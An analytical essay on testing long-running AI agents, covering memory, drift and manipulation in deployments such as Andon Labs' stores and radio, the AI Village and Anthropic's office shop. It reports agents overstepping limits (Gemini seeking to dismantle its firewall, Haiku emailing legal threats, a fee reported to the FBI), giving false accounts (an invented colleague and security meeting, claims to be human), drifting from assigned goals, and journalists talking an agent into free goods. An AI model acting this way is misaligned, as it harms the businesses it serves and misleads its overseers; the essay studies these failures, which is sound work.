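The store agent in San Francisco had a written rule on lateness but didn't use it. It wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring one worker, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder. Under the lateness rule, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one solo shift opened the store 68 minutes late. The agent logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. It had also told employees not to worry about being late, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), a summary of a report in Time.

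The handbook had dropped out of the agent's context but was still in storage. According to news reports, it "disappeared" from the agent's memory, but the agent found it when Andon Labs staff asked for "a deep memory search". Nothing in its daily work had prompted the agent to retrieve it, since a message from someone running late doesn't mention a handbook, and the agent didn't look for one on its own. The app-store agent's lost credentials are a similar failure.

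After finding the rule, the agent still proposed only a warning. Employment Practices Solutions says that a staff member then told the agent about several earlier warnings, given offline, and asked it to consider whether the worker was really the right fit. The agent recommended dismissal only after this. Andon Labs called its input a leading question. The agent received the handbook, the history of warnings and a strong hint in close succession, so it isn't possible to tell from the record which of them changed its recommendation.

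The offline warnings are a clear example of memory that people have and an agent lacks. If the agent's files didn't mention them, even a perfect search would have missed them. The accounts disagree, though. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports the agent had been issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months, in which case some of this history should have been in its records.

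The two reports also name different models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in The Next Web and Claude Opus 4.8 in The Star. Both probably ran the store at some point, because a dashboard that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson showed in his conference talk lists Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If so, one model probably wrote the handbook and a later one overlooked it. Saying that "the agent forgot" hides this change of model. The later model could get the handbook's contents only by reading it, and may never have had them in its context before the search.

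Andon Labs later replayed the dismissal decision with seven models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four models recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs then tried the older GPT-4o, which chose dismissal in 20% of runs. Andon Labs concluded that the most capable models would agree with the store agent and that weaker ones would hesitate.

Three runs per model are too few to say much about any one model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three runs, and the same chance of never doing so. If the replays began after the staff's reminder, they would also show only what a model decides once the handbook is in front of it, not whether it would have looked for the handbook. Testing that would mean starting the replays much earlier, before the first late arrivals, with the rule stored in a file.

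The replays of the next hiring decision come closer to an experiment on memory. Although the applicant to replace the dismissed worker had several warning signs, the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays (seven models, three runs each). Andon Labs then reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, and in 18 of the 21 replays they switched to checking references first. This effect is large, but the added history may not explain all of it. There was apparently no comparison group that received a reminder about something else, and a human who interrupts to bring up past problems also hints that the first answer was wrong.

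The memory had a weaker effect on the final decision. It made the agents more careful about the next step, but most of them didn't act on what that step turned up. The store agent couldn't reach any of the references, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, and in 17 of the 21 replays the agent did much the same. Andon Labs eventually made at least one successful reference check a condition, and the applicant didn't get the job.

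### Switching memory off on a live social network

Wilson and colleagues tested memory in a real online setting by putting 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for one week. The scaffold woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for around 400 sessions each. Four of the agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, formed a two-by-two design that varied memory and autonomy.

The researchers told the two high-autonomy agents to post freely on their own judgment. The two low-autonomy agents had to ask themselves before each post whether it was necessary, accurate and safe. In each pair, one agent kept its memory files as usual. The researchers wiped the other agent's files every session and told it to treat each session as completely fresh and not to refer to earlier interactions. A further agent ran with OpenClaw's default settings.

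| Agent | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy, memory | 89.0 | 18.6 | 8 |
| High autonomy, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Low autonomy, memory | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| Low autonomy, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Default settings | 91.9 | 7.8 | 8 |

The cautious agent without memory took part in 11 communities, while the cautious agent with memory took part in four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't get into the habit of returning to the same places, which would explain the difference. But the high-autonomy agents showed the opposite pattern, with eight communities for the agent with memory and five for the one without. Memory also went with longer posts at high autonomy but shorter posts at low autonomy.

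If this reversal is real, it counts against short tests. Kessler and Vesterlund's case for trusting the direction of a laboratory result assumes that other conditions don't reverse the effect, and here a change in the instructions seems to reverse it. But each cell had only one agent, and one agent may have found a lively thread on its first day and kept going back to it. The 400 sessions don't solve this, because all of an agent's sessions share the same history. The count of communities also isn't adjusted for how much each agent posted, and an agent that posts more has more chances to post in a new community.

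The study also disabled less memory than its labels suggest. OpenClaw kept one continuous session for each agent between wake-ups, with room for 200,000 tokens on Gemini, and summarized older material when the session filled up. Unless the wipe cleared this session too, the agents "without memory" may have had plenty of their past in the context window. Some notes may have remained as well, because another file, shared by all 13 agents, contained an instruction to save the time of their last visit in the memory folder, which contradicts the instruction not to write to memory. The study also left the agents' reputations and earlier posts intact on Moltbook, where every session began by checking notifications and answering comments.

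Changes to the persona file had much larger effects. Four more agents differed from the default only in that file, and their average lengths ranged from 9 to 261 words. Some of this variation is unsurprising because one file asked for a single precise sentence and another for complete explanations. Still, it suggests that a short episode with the right persona file could reproduce much of an agent's style without any history.

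Wilson and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues, in which 25 agents lived in a simulated town. Rumors and relationships in the town arose mainly from the agents' memory and reflection, and less from their initial descriptions. The two findings are compatible because whether memory matters depends heavily on which behavior someone is trying to compress. Agents need memory to spread a rumor but not to write long posts.

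### Three ways to carry a past into the laboratory

Experimenters who want an episode to begin on day 30 can invent a backstory, copy the real notes, or fork the whole deployment.

| Layer | Invented backstory | Real notes, copied | Deployment fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | Experimenters write it | Usually absent | Copied |
| Notes and summaries | Experimenters write them | Copied | Copied |
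| State of the surroundings | Experimenters build what they think of | Experimenters rebuild it to match the notes | Copied where it is digital |
| What other people remember | A script | A script | A simulator guesses from the records |

An invented backstory is the best way to isolate a cause. Experimenters can write two versions that differ in one sentence, give each to several hundred copies of the agent, and attribute any difference in behavior to that sentence. But a designer testing whether an AI manager enforces its attendance rules would almost certainly put the rules where the manager would read them. The most capable models would probably enforce them, and the test would miss what went wrong in San Francisco, where the agent didn't look at the rules it had.

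Notes copied from a field run preserve the agent's own omissions and mistakes. The agent logged only six of 17 late arrivals, for example, and few experimenters would think to invent a log with such gaps. But the laboratory still has to supply an inbox and invoices that agree with the copied notes.

More realistic surroundings don't always change behavior. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested this with Petri, an automated auditor that puts AI models through invented situations. They gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, and measured how hard its transcripts were to distinguish from real use. In audits for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking didn't change significantly. This is somewhat reassuring for people who rely on invented material, though a codebase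 isn't the same as an agent's own past, and the more realistic transcripts were still far from fully realistic.

### The deployment fork and the radio request

To make a deployment fork, Andon Labs preserves the agent's history, clones its environment and simulates everything that happens afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses a related method for ordinary chats, keeping the start of a saved conversation and regenerating the next reply.

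The replay of the radio request shows what a fork can add to a single incident. The song was "Erika", a marching song of the Wehrmacht (the armed forces of Nazi Germany), and Petersson reported how often each model played it:

| Model | Share of 25 runs in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Twenty-five runs are enough to distinguish Grok from Claude, but too few to estimate rates precisely. A result of about half is compatible with a true rate from roughly 30% to 70%. No plays in 25 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 11%, which could matter for a station that takes requests all day.

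The replay doesn't show whether the station's history affected the behavior. To find out, Andon Labs would also have to give the same four models the request with no history, or with only a short description of the station. If the rates were the same, the behavior wouldn't depend on accumulated memory, and a one-line prompt would have worked as well as the fork. If Gemini played the song half the time with the history and almost never without it, the months on air would have had an effect that a short test misses.

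It is also unclear whether the song was played for the same reason each time. After listeners complained, the real station apologized on air and said the song had slipped through as supposed folk music. In some of the replays, however, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the song had historical baggage and that it needed to be careful, then played it anyway. The apology suggests the model hadn't recognized the problem, while in these replays it did but failed to act on it. An agent's explanation after a complaint isn't very reliable evidence of why it did something, so the cause may have been the same in both cases. The fork reproduces the behavior well but doesn't establish whether it was.

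Andon Labs could use the apology to test the agent's memory by copying the station just before and just after it, then sending each copy the same request. The copies' histories would differ almost only in the complaints and the apology, so a drop in the rate from the first copy to the second would show how much the agent learned from them. Repeating the test on a copy from a month later would show whether the lesson survived in the agent's notes.

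Petersson also claims that forks dramatically reduce simulation awareness. He says that in the first few turns it is "absolutely impossible" for the model to know that it is in a simulation, but he gave no figures. In a live demonstration, he forked the San Francisco store and asked the agent whether it thought it was in a simulation. He expected it to say that it couldn't tell, which in his experience is what unsuspecting agents say. It instead replied that it was running "a very real store", which he also took as a sign of unawareness. A question like this can detect an agent that openly says it is in a simulation, but not one that suspects a test and denies it.

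The benefit should be greatest at the start, before the simulator has written much of the context. The original vending simulation used a window of 30,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per exchange, ten exchanges would replace a sixth of that window, and 60 would replace all of it, leaving the real past only in the notes and files.

### What a fork doesn't preserve

When Andon Labs put Claude, GPT and Grok into the cloned radio station, each inherited notes and a show that Gemini had built up and that they might never have produced themselves. This matters less if the aim is to predict what happens when an operator changes models, because the new model inherits the old one's notes in a real business too. This happened at the Stockholm café when GPT replaced Gemini, and apparently with the store's handbook as well. But we can't tell from the 0% for Claude Opus 4.8 how Claude would treat the request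 after months of running its own station.

Andon Labs could find out, because its four stations have different histories. It could fork all four and run each of the four models 25 times in each fork, for a total of 400 runs. If Claude refused the song in every fork and Grok played it in every fork, the difference would come from the model rather than the history. If every model was more willing to play it in the Gemini station's fork, the cause would be something in that station's history.

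No number of runs will reproduce the real people, though. In a fork of the San Francisco store, the simulated employee should behave like someone who has learned that the manager doesn't mind lateness. The simulator can get this only from the records, and the agent's log records just six late arrivals. A simulated employee based on that log would be far more punctual than the real one, so the agent would have fewer reasons to look for its handbook.

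## Slow drift over days and weeks

An agent's behavior can change over a run even when its notes stay accurate. Suppose a café agent answers complaints with a careful apology in its first week and with one curt line in its fifth. It may have drifted, meaning that the run's own history has changed its behavior, but four other causes can produce the same log.

### Four look-alikes

A *rare error* has the same small chance of occurring every day, like the steady agent's 1% daily misstep, and turns up late only because a long run gives it more chances. A *full context* makes many models worse at their work, whatever the text in it is about. *Changed surroundings* can make a new behavior sensible; for example, a café running out of money may have good reason to offer fewer refunds. The operators may also have introduced a *new model or prompt*, as Andon Labs did in Stockholm.

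To separate these, experimenters could take a complaint that got a curt reply on day 30 and send it to fresh copies of the agent, with the current model and prompt, while varying what else the copies receive. Compared with day 30, curt replies should then appear this often:

| Cause | Complaint alone | Complaint plus the current facts | Complaint plus unrelated text as long as the history |
|---|---|---|---|
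| Rare error | As often | As often | As often |
| Full context | Less often | Less often | As often |
| Changed surroundings | Less often | As often | Less often |
| New model or prompt | As often | As often | As often |
| Drift | Less often | Less often | Less often |

A rare error and a new model give the same results here, so the experimenters would also have to try the old model and prompt. Real cases will mix several causes. Drift and changed surroundings are the hardest to separate, because the agent's own decisions may have left the café short of money. To tell them apart, the experimenters need to know whether a fresh agent with an accurate account of the situation would do the same.

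Some researchers use "drift" more broadly. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes three explanations: old information crowds the context, the inputs grow less like the training data, and the agent's outputs come back as inputs, so that one needlessly long reply leads to more. The first is the same problem as a full context. The third is the clearest case of drift in the sense used here, because it depends on what the agent did earlier.

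Operators don't always know about a change of model. In the winter of 2025–26, the published reasoning of the AI Village's two Gemini agents became relaxed, full of phrases like "easy peasy", while their chat messages and memories stayed as dramatic as before. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model had started summarizing the reasoning, which would mean that the new tone came from the summaries rather than from a change in the agents.

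### Vending-Bench in 2025

Backlund and Petersson ran the first controlled test of how well agents keep performing over a long run, though the models they tested are now far out of date. The agent has a simple job in a simulated vending machine business. It orders stock by email and tells a sub-agent, which stands in for human labor, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it can't pay for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, played once for five hours.

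| Player | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Mean day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average but sold nothing in one run. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within days. This looks more like an early obstacle that most runs didn't get past than a slow decline.

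The obstacle was usually a delivery that hadn't arrived yet. A supplier's email gave an arrival date, and that morning the agent assumed the goods were already there, although they might come later in the day. It told the sub-agent to restock, and the sub-agent reported that there was nothing to stock. The agent then tried to fix the problem, although waiting a few hours would have been enough.

Each model then behaved differently. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that its account was still being charged the $2 fee, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so it called no tools for about 1,300 messages. Haiku, which had checked its inventory only once and too early, emailed the supplier daily threats of legal action and cut the notice period from 30 days to one second.

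A laboratory could reproduce the mistake about the delivery in a single simulated morning. Haiku's one-second notice is a better candidate for drift, since Haiku seems to take the tone of each email from the last one. Researchers could test this by deleting the earlier threats from the context halfway through and checking whether the next email is polite. Backlund and Petersson didn't try that, but one of their runs shows that a breakdown can end without outside help. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and filled more than 800 messages with despair and stories about itself. It then noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

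The paper concludes that the breakdowns don't come from a full context. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the 30,000-token memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. But that figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory filled on day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight is about 0.81.

Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove that full memory causes breakdowns. An agent that uses many messages per simulated day fills its memory and reaches the 2,000-message limit on earlier dates, so both numbers shrink together. The timing is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled.

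Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini five times at each of three memory sizes (10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens), and the agents with more memory did worse. This counts against forgetting as the main cause, because the agent with 10,000 tokens forgets the most. It also suggests that longer context may itself hurt performance. With so few runs and such scattered results, though, the difference could be due to chance.

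Vending-Bench 2 is a harder test for later models. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, and as of July 2026 the top models reached a small fraction of that, according to Epoch AI. This gap doesn't measure drift, because the score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs. An agent that stays coherent all year but bargains badly also scores low, and the average doesn't show whether the agent lost coherence in one of the five runs.

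### The shop agent's claim to be human

The agent running Anthropic's office shop broke down over less than a day. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent's replies turned irritable and it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products by hand, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

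Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent sent a burst of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, which never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was human. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

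Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. It mentions that parts of the setup were somewhat deceptive. For example, the agent's instructions described its Slack conversations with people as email.

A rare error could explain how the episode started. Models of that period often invented details, and Tekofsky reports that early-2025 agents in the AI Village also occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person, so the claim probably didn't depend on the shop's history. The escalation looks more like drift, though over hours instead of weeks. Each false statement stayed in the context, and for most of a day later replies agreed with it instead of contradicting it.

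Experimenters could fork the deployment just before the Sarah message to measure how often the agent invents a colleague, and just after it to measure how often that invention leads the agent to claim it is wearing a blazer. They could also change the date to 1 May. The agent seems to have needed a story that made sense of everything it had said, and April Fool's Day happened to provide one. On another date the episode might have lasted much longer. If so, a laboratory that reproduced the trigger perfectly could still get the length of the episode badly wrong.

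### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile environment

Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the AI Village in April 2025 and was still there in November 2026, after more than 2,000 active hours. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a guest post that describes the agent as a natural case study of "compounding misalignment". The AI Village's staff also name Gemini 2.5 Pro among their most notable examples of goal drift.

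The compounding seems to have begun with misclicks. During a contest to sell merchandise in 2025, Gemini recorded its failed clicks as faults in the system. Tekofsky suggests that this led it to expect the next failed click to be a fault too. It spent two weeks convinced it was trapped and published a plea for help. Later it led the other agents through a week of debugging that produced a list of 26 bugs. In December the project's director told the agents their problems were mostly user error, and Gemini wrote in its memory that its whole catalog of named failures came from its own mistakes. But Kozobarich and Horwitz recount that the pattern returned at a chess tournament, which Gemini quit after accusing staff of not taking its bug reports seriously.

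A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how this kind of compounding can work. Suppose the agent's notes begin with two failed clicks, one labeled "my mistake" and one labeled "bug", and each new failed click gets the label "bug" with a probability equal to the share of bug labels so far. After 20 more failed clicks, every number of new bug labels from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the chance of at least 18 is 3 in 21, or about 14%. If the agent chose each label by tossing a coin, the chance would be about 0.02%.

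Agents that start out identical can therefore end up with opposite beliefs because of luck in the first few labels. Yet the average share of bug labels across many agents stays at one half throughout. A laboratory that reported only the average would find no drift, even if many of its runs had moved far in one direction or the other. To detect this kind of drift, researchers have to measure how far apart the runs spread.

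The real agent probably didn't start out so evenly balanced. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, says that staff give the Gemini agents extra reminders about how to click because they kept making the same mistakes, so the agent regularly had failed clicks to misread. Gemini 3 Pro, which had a separate memory, also came to treat the Village as an adversary. That suggests the cause is something the two models share. But the agents read the same group chat, so the belief may have spread between them, and Kozobarich and Horwitz saw even the usually trusting Claude agents start to believe in the bugs.

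Tekofsky acknowledges that a run with only one copy of each agent can't settle this. The closest thing to a second copy is a Claude Opus 4.5 that the staff added on a different scaffold. Binksmith says that over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between it and the original Opus 4.5. This suggests that separate histories don't always make agents differ, at least in competence.

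### The nine-minute recovery

By June 2026 Gemini was blaming a hostile adversary for its troubles. In one week it documented "systemic hostile attacks" 58 times, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), and it was looking for tools to dismantle its firewall. On 22 June the staff asked all the other agents to help. They told Gemini it might be wrong, asked it to leave the firewall alone, and suggested ordinary checks, such as downloading a web page and simulating a program installation. The checks succeeded, and Gemini formally retracted its theory.

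AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that Gemini recovered in nine minutes. The machine-written summary in *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* gives about three hours, but it includes the time until Gemini had installed the software it wanted and published a site with it. A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory. Gemini accepted its assigned goals again, though it was no better at them, and it now blamed its failures on bugs instead of an enemy.

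Such a quick recovery doesn't show that the history caused the problem and the model was sound. The model's weights were the same before and after, so any recovery had to come through text, and text can work fast whatever the cause. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, for example, models lost some of their usual helpful-assistant manner as the sessions went on. Shortening the context to a summary didn't reliably bring it back, but inserting a single exchange did. The paper describes this exchange as something that makes models more compliant in general, not as a specific remedy for drift, so its success doesn't identify what went wrong.

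The speed suggests that the belief had lasted because weeks of notes about the adversary apparently contained no simple test of whether the network was down. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes another Village agent on the general problem: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

The recovery was also less complete than it looked in June. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, another machine-written summary, says the retraction "didn't hold for long". In November the agent twice raised a false alarm that its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread a list. It also reported that a site's search was completely broken, then conceded that its own testing was at fault.

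The agent's specific belief in an adversary probably came from its history, which would explain why other text could remove it. The habit of blaming the tools before checking probably comes from the model and produces new beliefs of the same kind. If so, a short episode with a few failed clicks could reproduce the habit, but reproducing the manifesto would take a long run or a copied memory. The Village could test this by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro an empty memory and several weeks of clicking, and by giving the old memory to a different model.

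### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Experimenters have swapped histories between models in this way, but in a much simpler setting. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low, while news articles and emails from stakeholders argued for a competing goal, such as profit. None of these messages ordered the agent to change its goal, but once it did, it received articles praising the new direction. Each of the 30 steps represented one quarter, for a total of seven and a half simulated years.

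The drift score measures how far the pressure lowers the share of available money the agent puts into stocks that fit its assigned goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. Across four models and 20 runs of each setup, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions also told the agent that the assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other completely.

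Much of the apparent drift under the plain instructions may have been one of the look-alikes. A fund manager who hears that stakeholders are worried about polluted groundwater might reasonably buy cleaner stocks if no instruction says to ignore them. A fresh agent might do the same after reading those emails.

A second test gives stronger evidence of drift. The agent first pursued profit as a temporary goal for up to 64 steps, then had to return to low emissions for the last ten. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and in the hardest versions it was only slightly slow to sell the old ones.

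Newer models resist the original pressure almost completely. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-step test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and only the old GPT-4o mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations. The paper also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where they must rank insured patients first while deaths and messages from the administration push them toward treating the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the instruction for 45 steps.

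It is debatable whether holding out is good in that case, and an agent that gives way may be following values it had from the start. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) supports this. It added codebase comments that argued against the agent's instructions, and tested three models on three pairs of values, with ten runs of each setup. Agents were more likely to break instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that protected them. Violations also tended to increase during a run, mainly under pressure, which is closer to real drift than a difference present from the first step. The paper says it can't establish the cause with confidence.

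Some effects of history appear even in short runs. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, of which 90% had gone the same way. The earlier judgments biased the new ones, but 50 had about the same effect as five. The paper connects this to Dongre and colleagues, who found that drift in conversations levels off. If agents behave the same way, a short episode can measure most of the effect. However, the models in this study only answered yes or no. They kept no notes and changed nothing in their surroundings, so the study leaves out much of what could compound in a café.

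### Ways to speed drift up

Few laboratories can wait weeks for drift to appear, so researchers have looked for ways to produce it quickly. The easiest is to pad the agent's history with filler. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. In nearly all cases, the models drifted much less than they did with the real history. Padding is therefore a poor way to produce drift but a good control for the effect of a full context, although months of real invoices are probably harder to ignore than one repeated token.

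They also replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings to see whether it would copy its own bad examples. Drift scores rose with the number of examples, which they take as suggestive evidence that drift comes mainly from matching patterns in the context. But an agent that copies random strings calls no tools, so it gets the maximum score without adopting another goal. This failure is closer to o3-mini typing out its tool calls as ordinary text than to a manager changing priorities.

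Arike and colleagues found that blunt demands caused less drift than messages that appealed to the model's helpfulness, such as descriptions of what pension funds would gain. A laboratory that makes its simulated customers more aggressive may therefore end up testing whether the agent resists bullying, even though friendly persuasion caused the drift in the field.

A simulated clock advances the date quickly, but drift probably depends more on what the agent reads and writes than on the date. After a simulated month containing 30 exchanges, the agent has only those 30 exchanges as history. The date itself can still matter, as it did on 1 April in the office shop.

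The most effective way so far to induce drift is to give an agent another agent's drifted history. Menon and colleagues took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had newer models continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, moved further toward the wrong goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. In the emergency room setting, the same method had much less effect, and only Qwen3-235B failed to recover fully.

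When Menon and colleagues repeated the exercise with a temporary goal, most models recognized the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong stocks they had inherited. GPT-5-mini's trouble in the first version came largely from unclear instructions, since it recovered consistently once the prompt said that the budget included stocks it already held. Because every continuation started from the same GPT-4o mini run, the repeated runs can't show how much the results depend on that run's details. The method measures whether an agent can correct a course that another agent set, but not whether it would have set that course itself.

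A more general objection to every fast method is that a large dose given quickly may work differently from a small dose given slowly. For example, a shop agent with a 30,000-token context window and 500-token exchanges sees only the last 60 exchanges. If one customer in 20 presses for a discount, the window holds about three such requests, whether it is day 3 or day 90. A laboratory that sends 30 requests in a row fills half the window with them. If agents copy the patterns in their context, the agent will give in to discount requests in the laboratory that it would not give in to in the shop.

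The fast version can also miss drift that the slow one would produce. Over three months, the agent may write "regulars expect 10% off" in its notes and then offer the discount without being asked, so customers learn to expect it. In a run much longer than the context window, drift can last only through notes, surroundings or other people's memories. The fund experiments kept the whole history in the context, so they tested drift that arises from the context itself.

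Researchers could measure how much speed matters by spreading the same 30 discount requests over 30, 300 and 1,500 exchanges, filling the gaps with ordinary business and letting the agent keep notes as usual. If the agent gives the same discounts at the end of all three, the fast version is a fair substitute, at least over that range. If the discounts grow or shrink as the requests spread out, the direction of the change shows whether the fast version understates or overstates them. The slowest version would use up to 45 million tokens per run, a little less than two runs of the original vending business.

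## Customers, suppliers and strangers with their own motives

Researchers who send an agent 30 discount requests in a laboratory have to decide who is asking. Customers at Anthropic's office shop had their own reasons for wanting a discount, and they could see which reasons had worked for their colleagues.

Unlike a script, counterparties like these have aims that the experimenters don't set. They can learn the agent's weaknesses, tell others about them and return later to exploit them. They can also lose interest and leave.

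Laboratories and field runs use several kinds of people and programs in this role, listed here from the least to the most independent:

| Who deals with the agent | Own aims | Learns weaknesses | Tells others | Returns later | Walks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No | No | No | If scripted | If scripted |
| Language model in a role | Assigned | Within one conversation | Only if experimenters connect the copies | Only with saved memory | Seldom |
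| Paid participant | Assigned | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Can quit the study |
| Colleague of the experimenters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member of the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two are *simulated counterparties*. A language model ranks higher if experimenters give it a memory and something to gain. In Andon Labs' simulation, for example, competing vendor agents formed price cartels without being asked to.

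Paid participants are an imperfect substitute for customers because their willingness to buy comes from their instructions. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) points out that someone told to book a flight will never decide against flying.

### Discounts in Anthropic's office shop

The shop was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Its instructions allowed it to stock more than snacks and drinks.

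One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal. Others then wanted metal, and the agent began stocking what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of cubes that the agent then sold at a loss. The agent also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It said only that it would keep the request in mind.

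Employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted them. It gave away a few items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed out that employees made up about 99% of its customers, the agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

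Separate episodes would miss most of this spread. Suppose each of 50 customers has a 2% chance of finding an argument that gets a discount. If each customer deals with a fresh copy of the agent, on average one of them gets the discount. The chance that at least one customer finds such an argument is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If the customers share a chat channel and all use a successful argument once it appears, on average 32 of them get the discount, even though the agent is no easier to persuade.

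### New models, procedures and a manager

The shop did much better in its second phase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. It's hard to say why, because Anthropic changed so much at once.

Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7. The agent got a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. A separate agent took over T-shirts and other merchandise, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

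Anthropic also appointed a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as the shopkeeper's manager. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. The manager would have looked successful in a laboratory test that counted only discounts. But it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up an item's entire price, while a discount gave up only part. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

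Anthropic thinks the new procedures were among the most useful changes and that the manager may have made things worse. Both agents ran on the same model, and the manager had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. Anthropic also says it helped that the employees who were the shop's customers had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. So some of the improvement came from the customers, and a laboratory comparison of the old and new agents with the same simulated customers would have missed it.

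Employees who tired of asking for discounts found other ways to test the shop. One proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. The shopkeeper believed the claim, confused naming the manager with electing one, and announced that a human employee was now the chief executive.

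Counterparties can also protect an agent, as they did with the onion contract. In an episode with only one simulated customer, the agents would have signed it, because nobody else would have been there to object.

### The newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to trick the agent running the shop, so the company offered the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, covers three weeks with two versions of the agent.

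The first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. An investigative reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. A colleague invented a company rule requiring it to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero. The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

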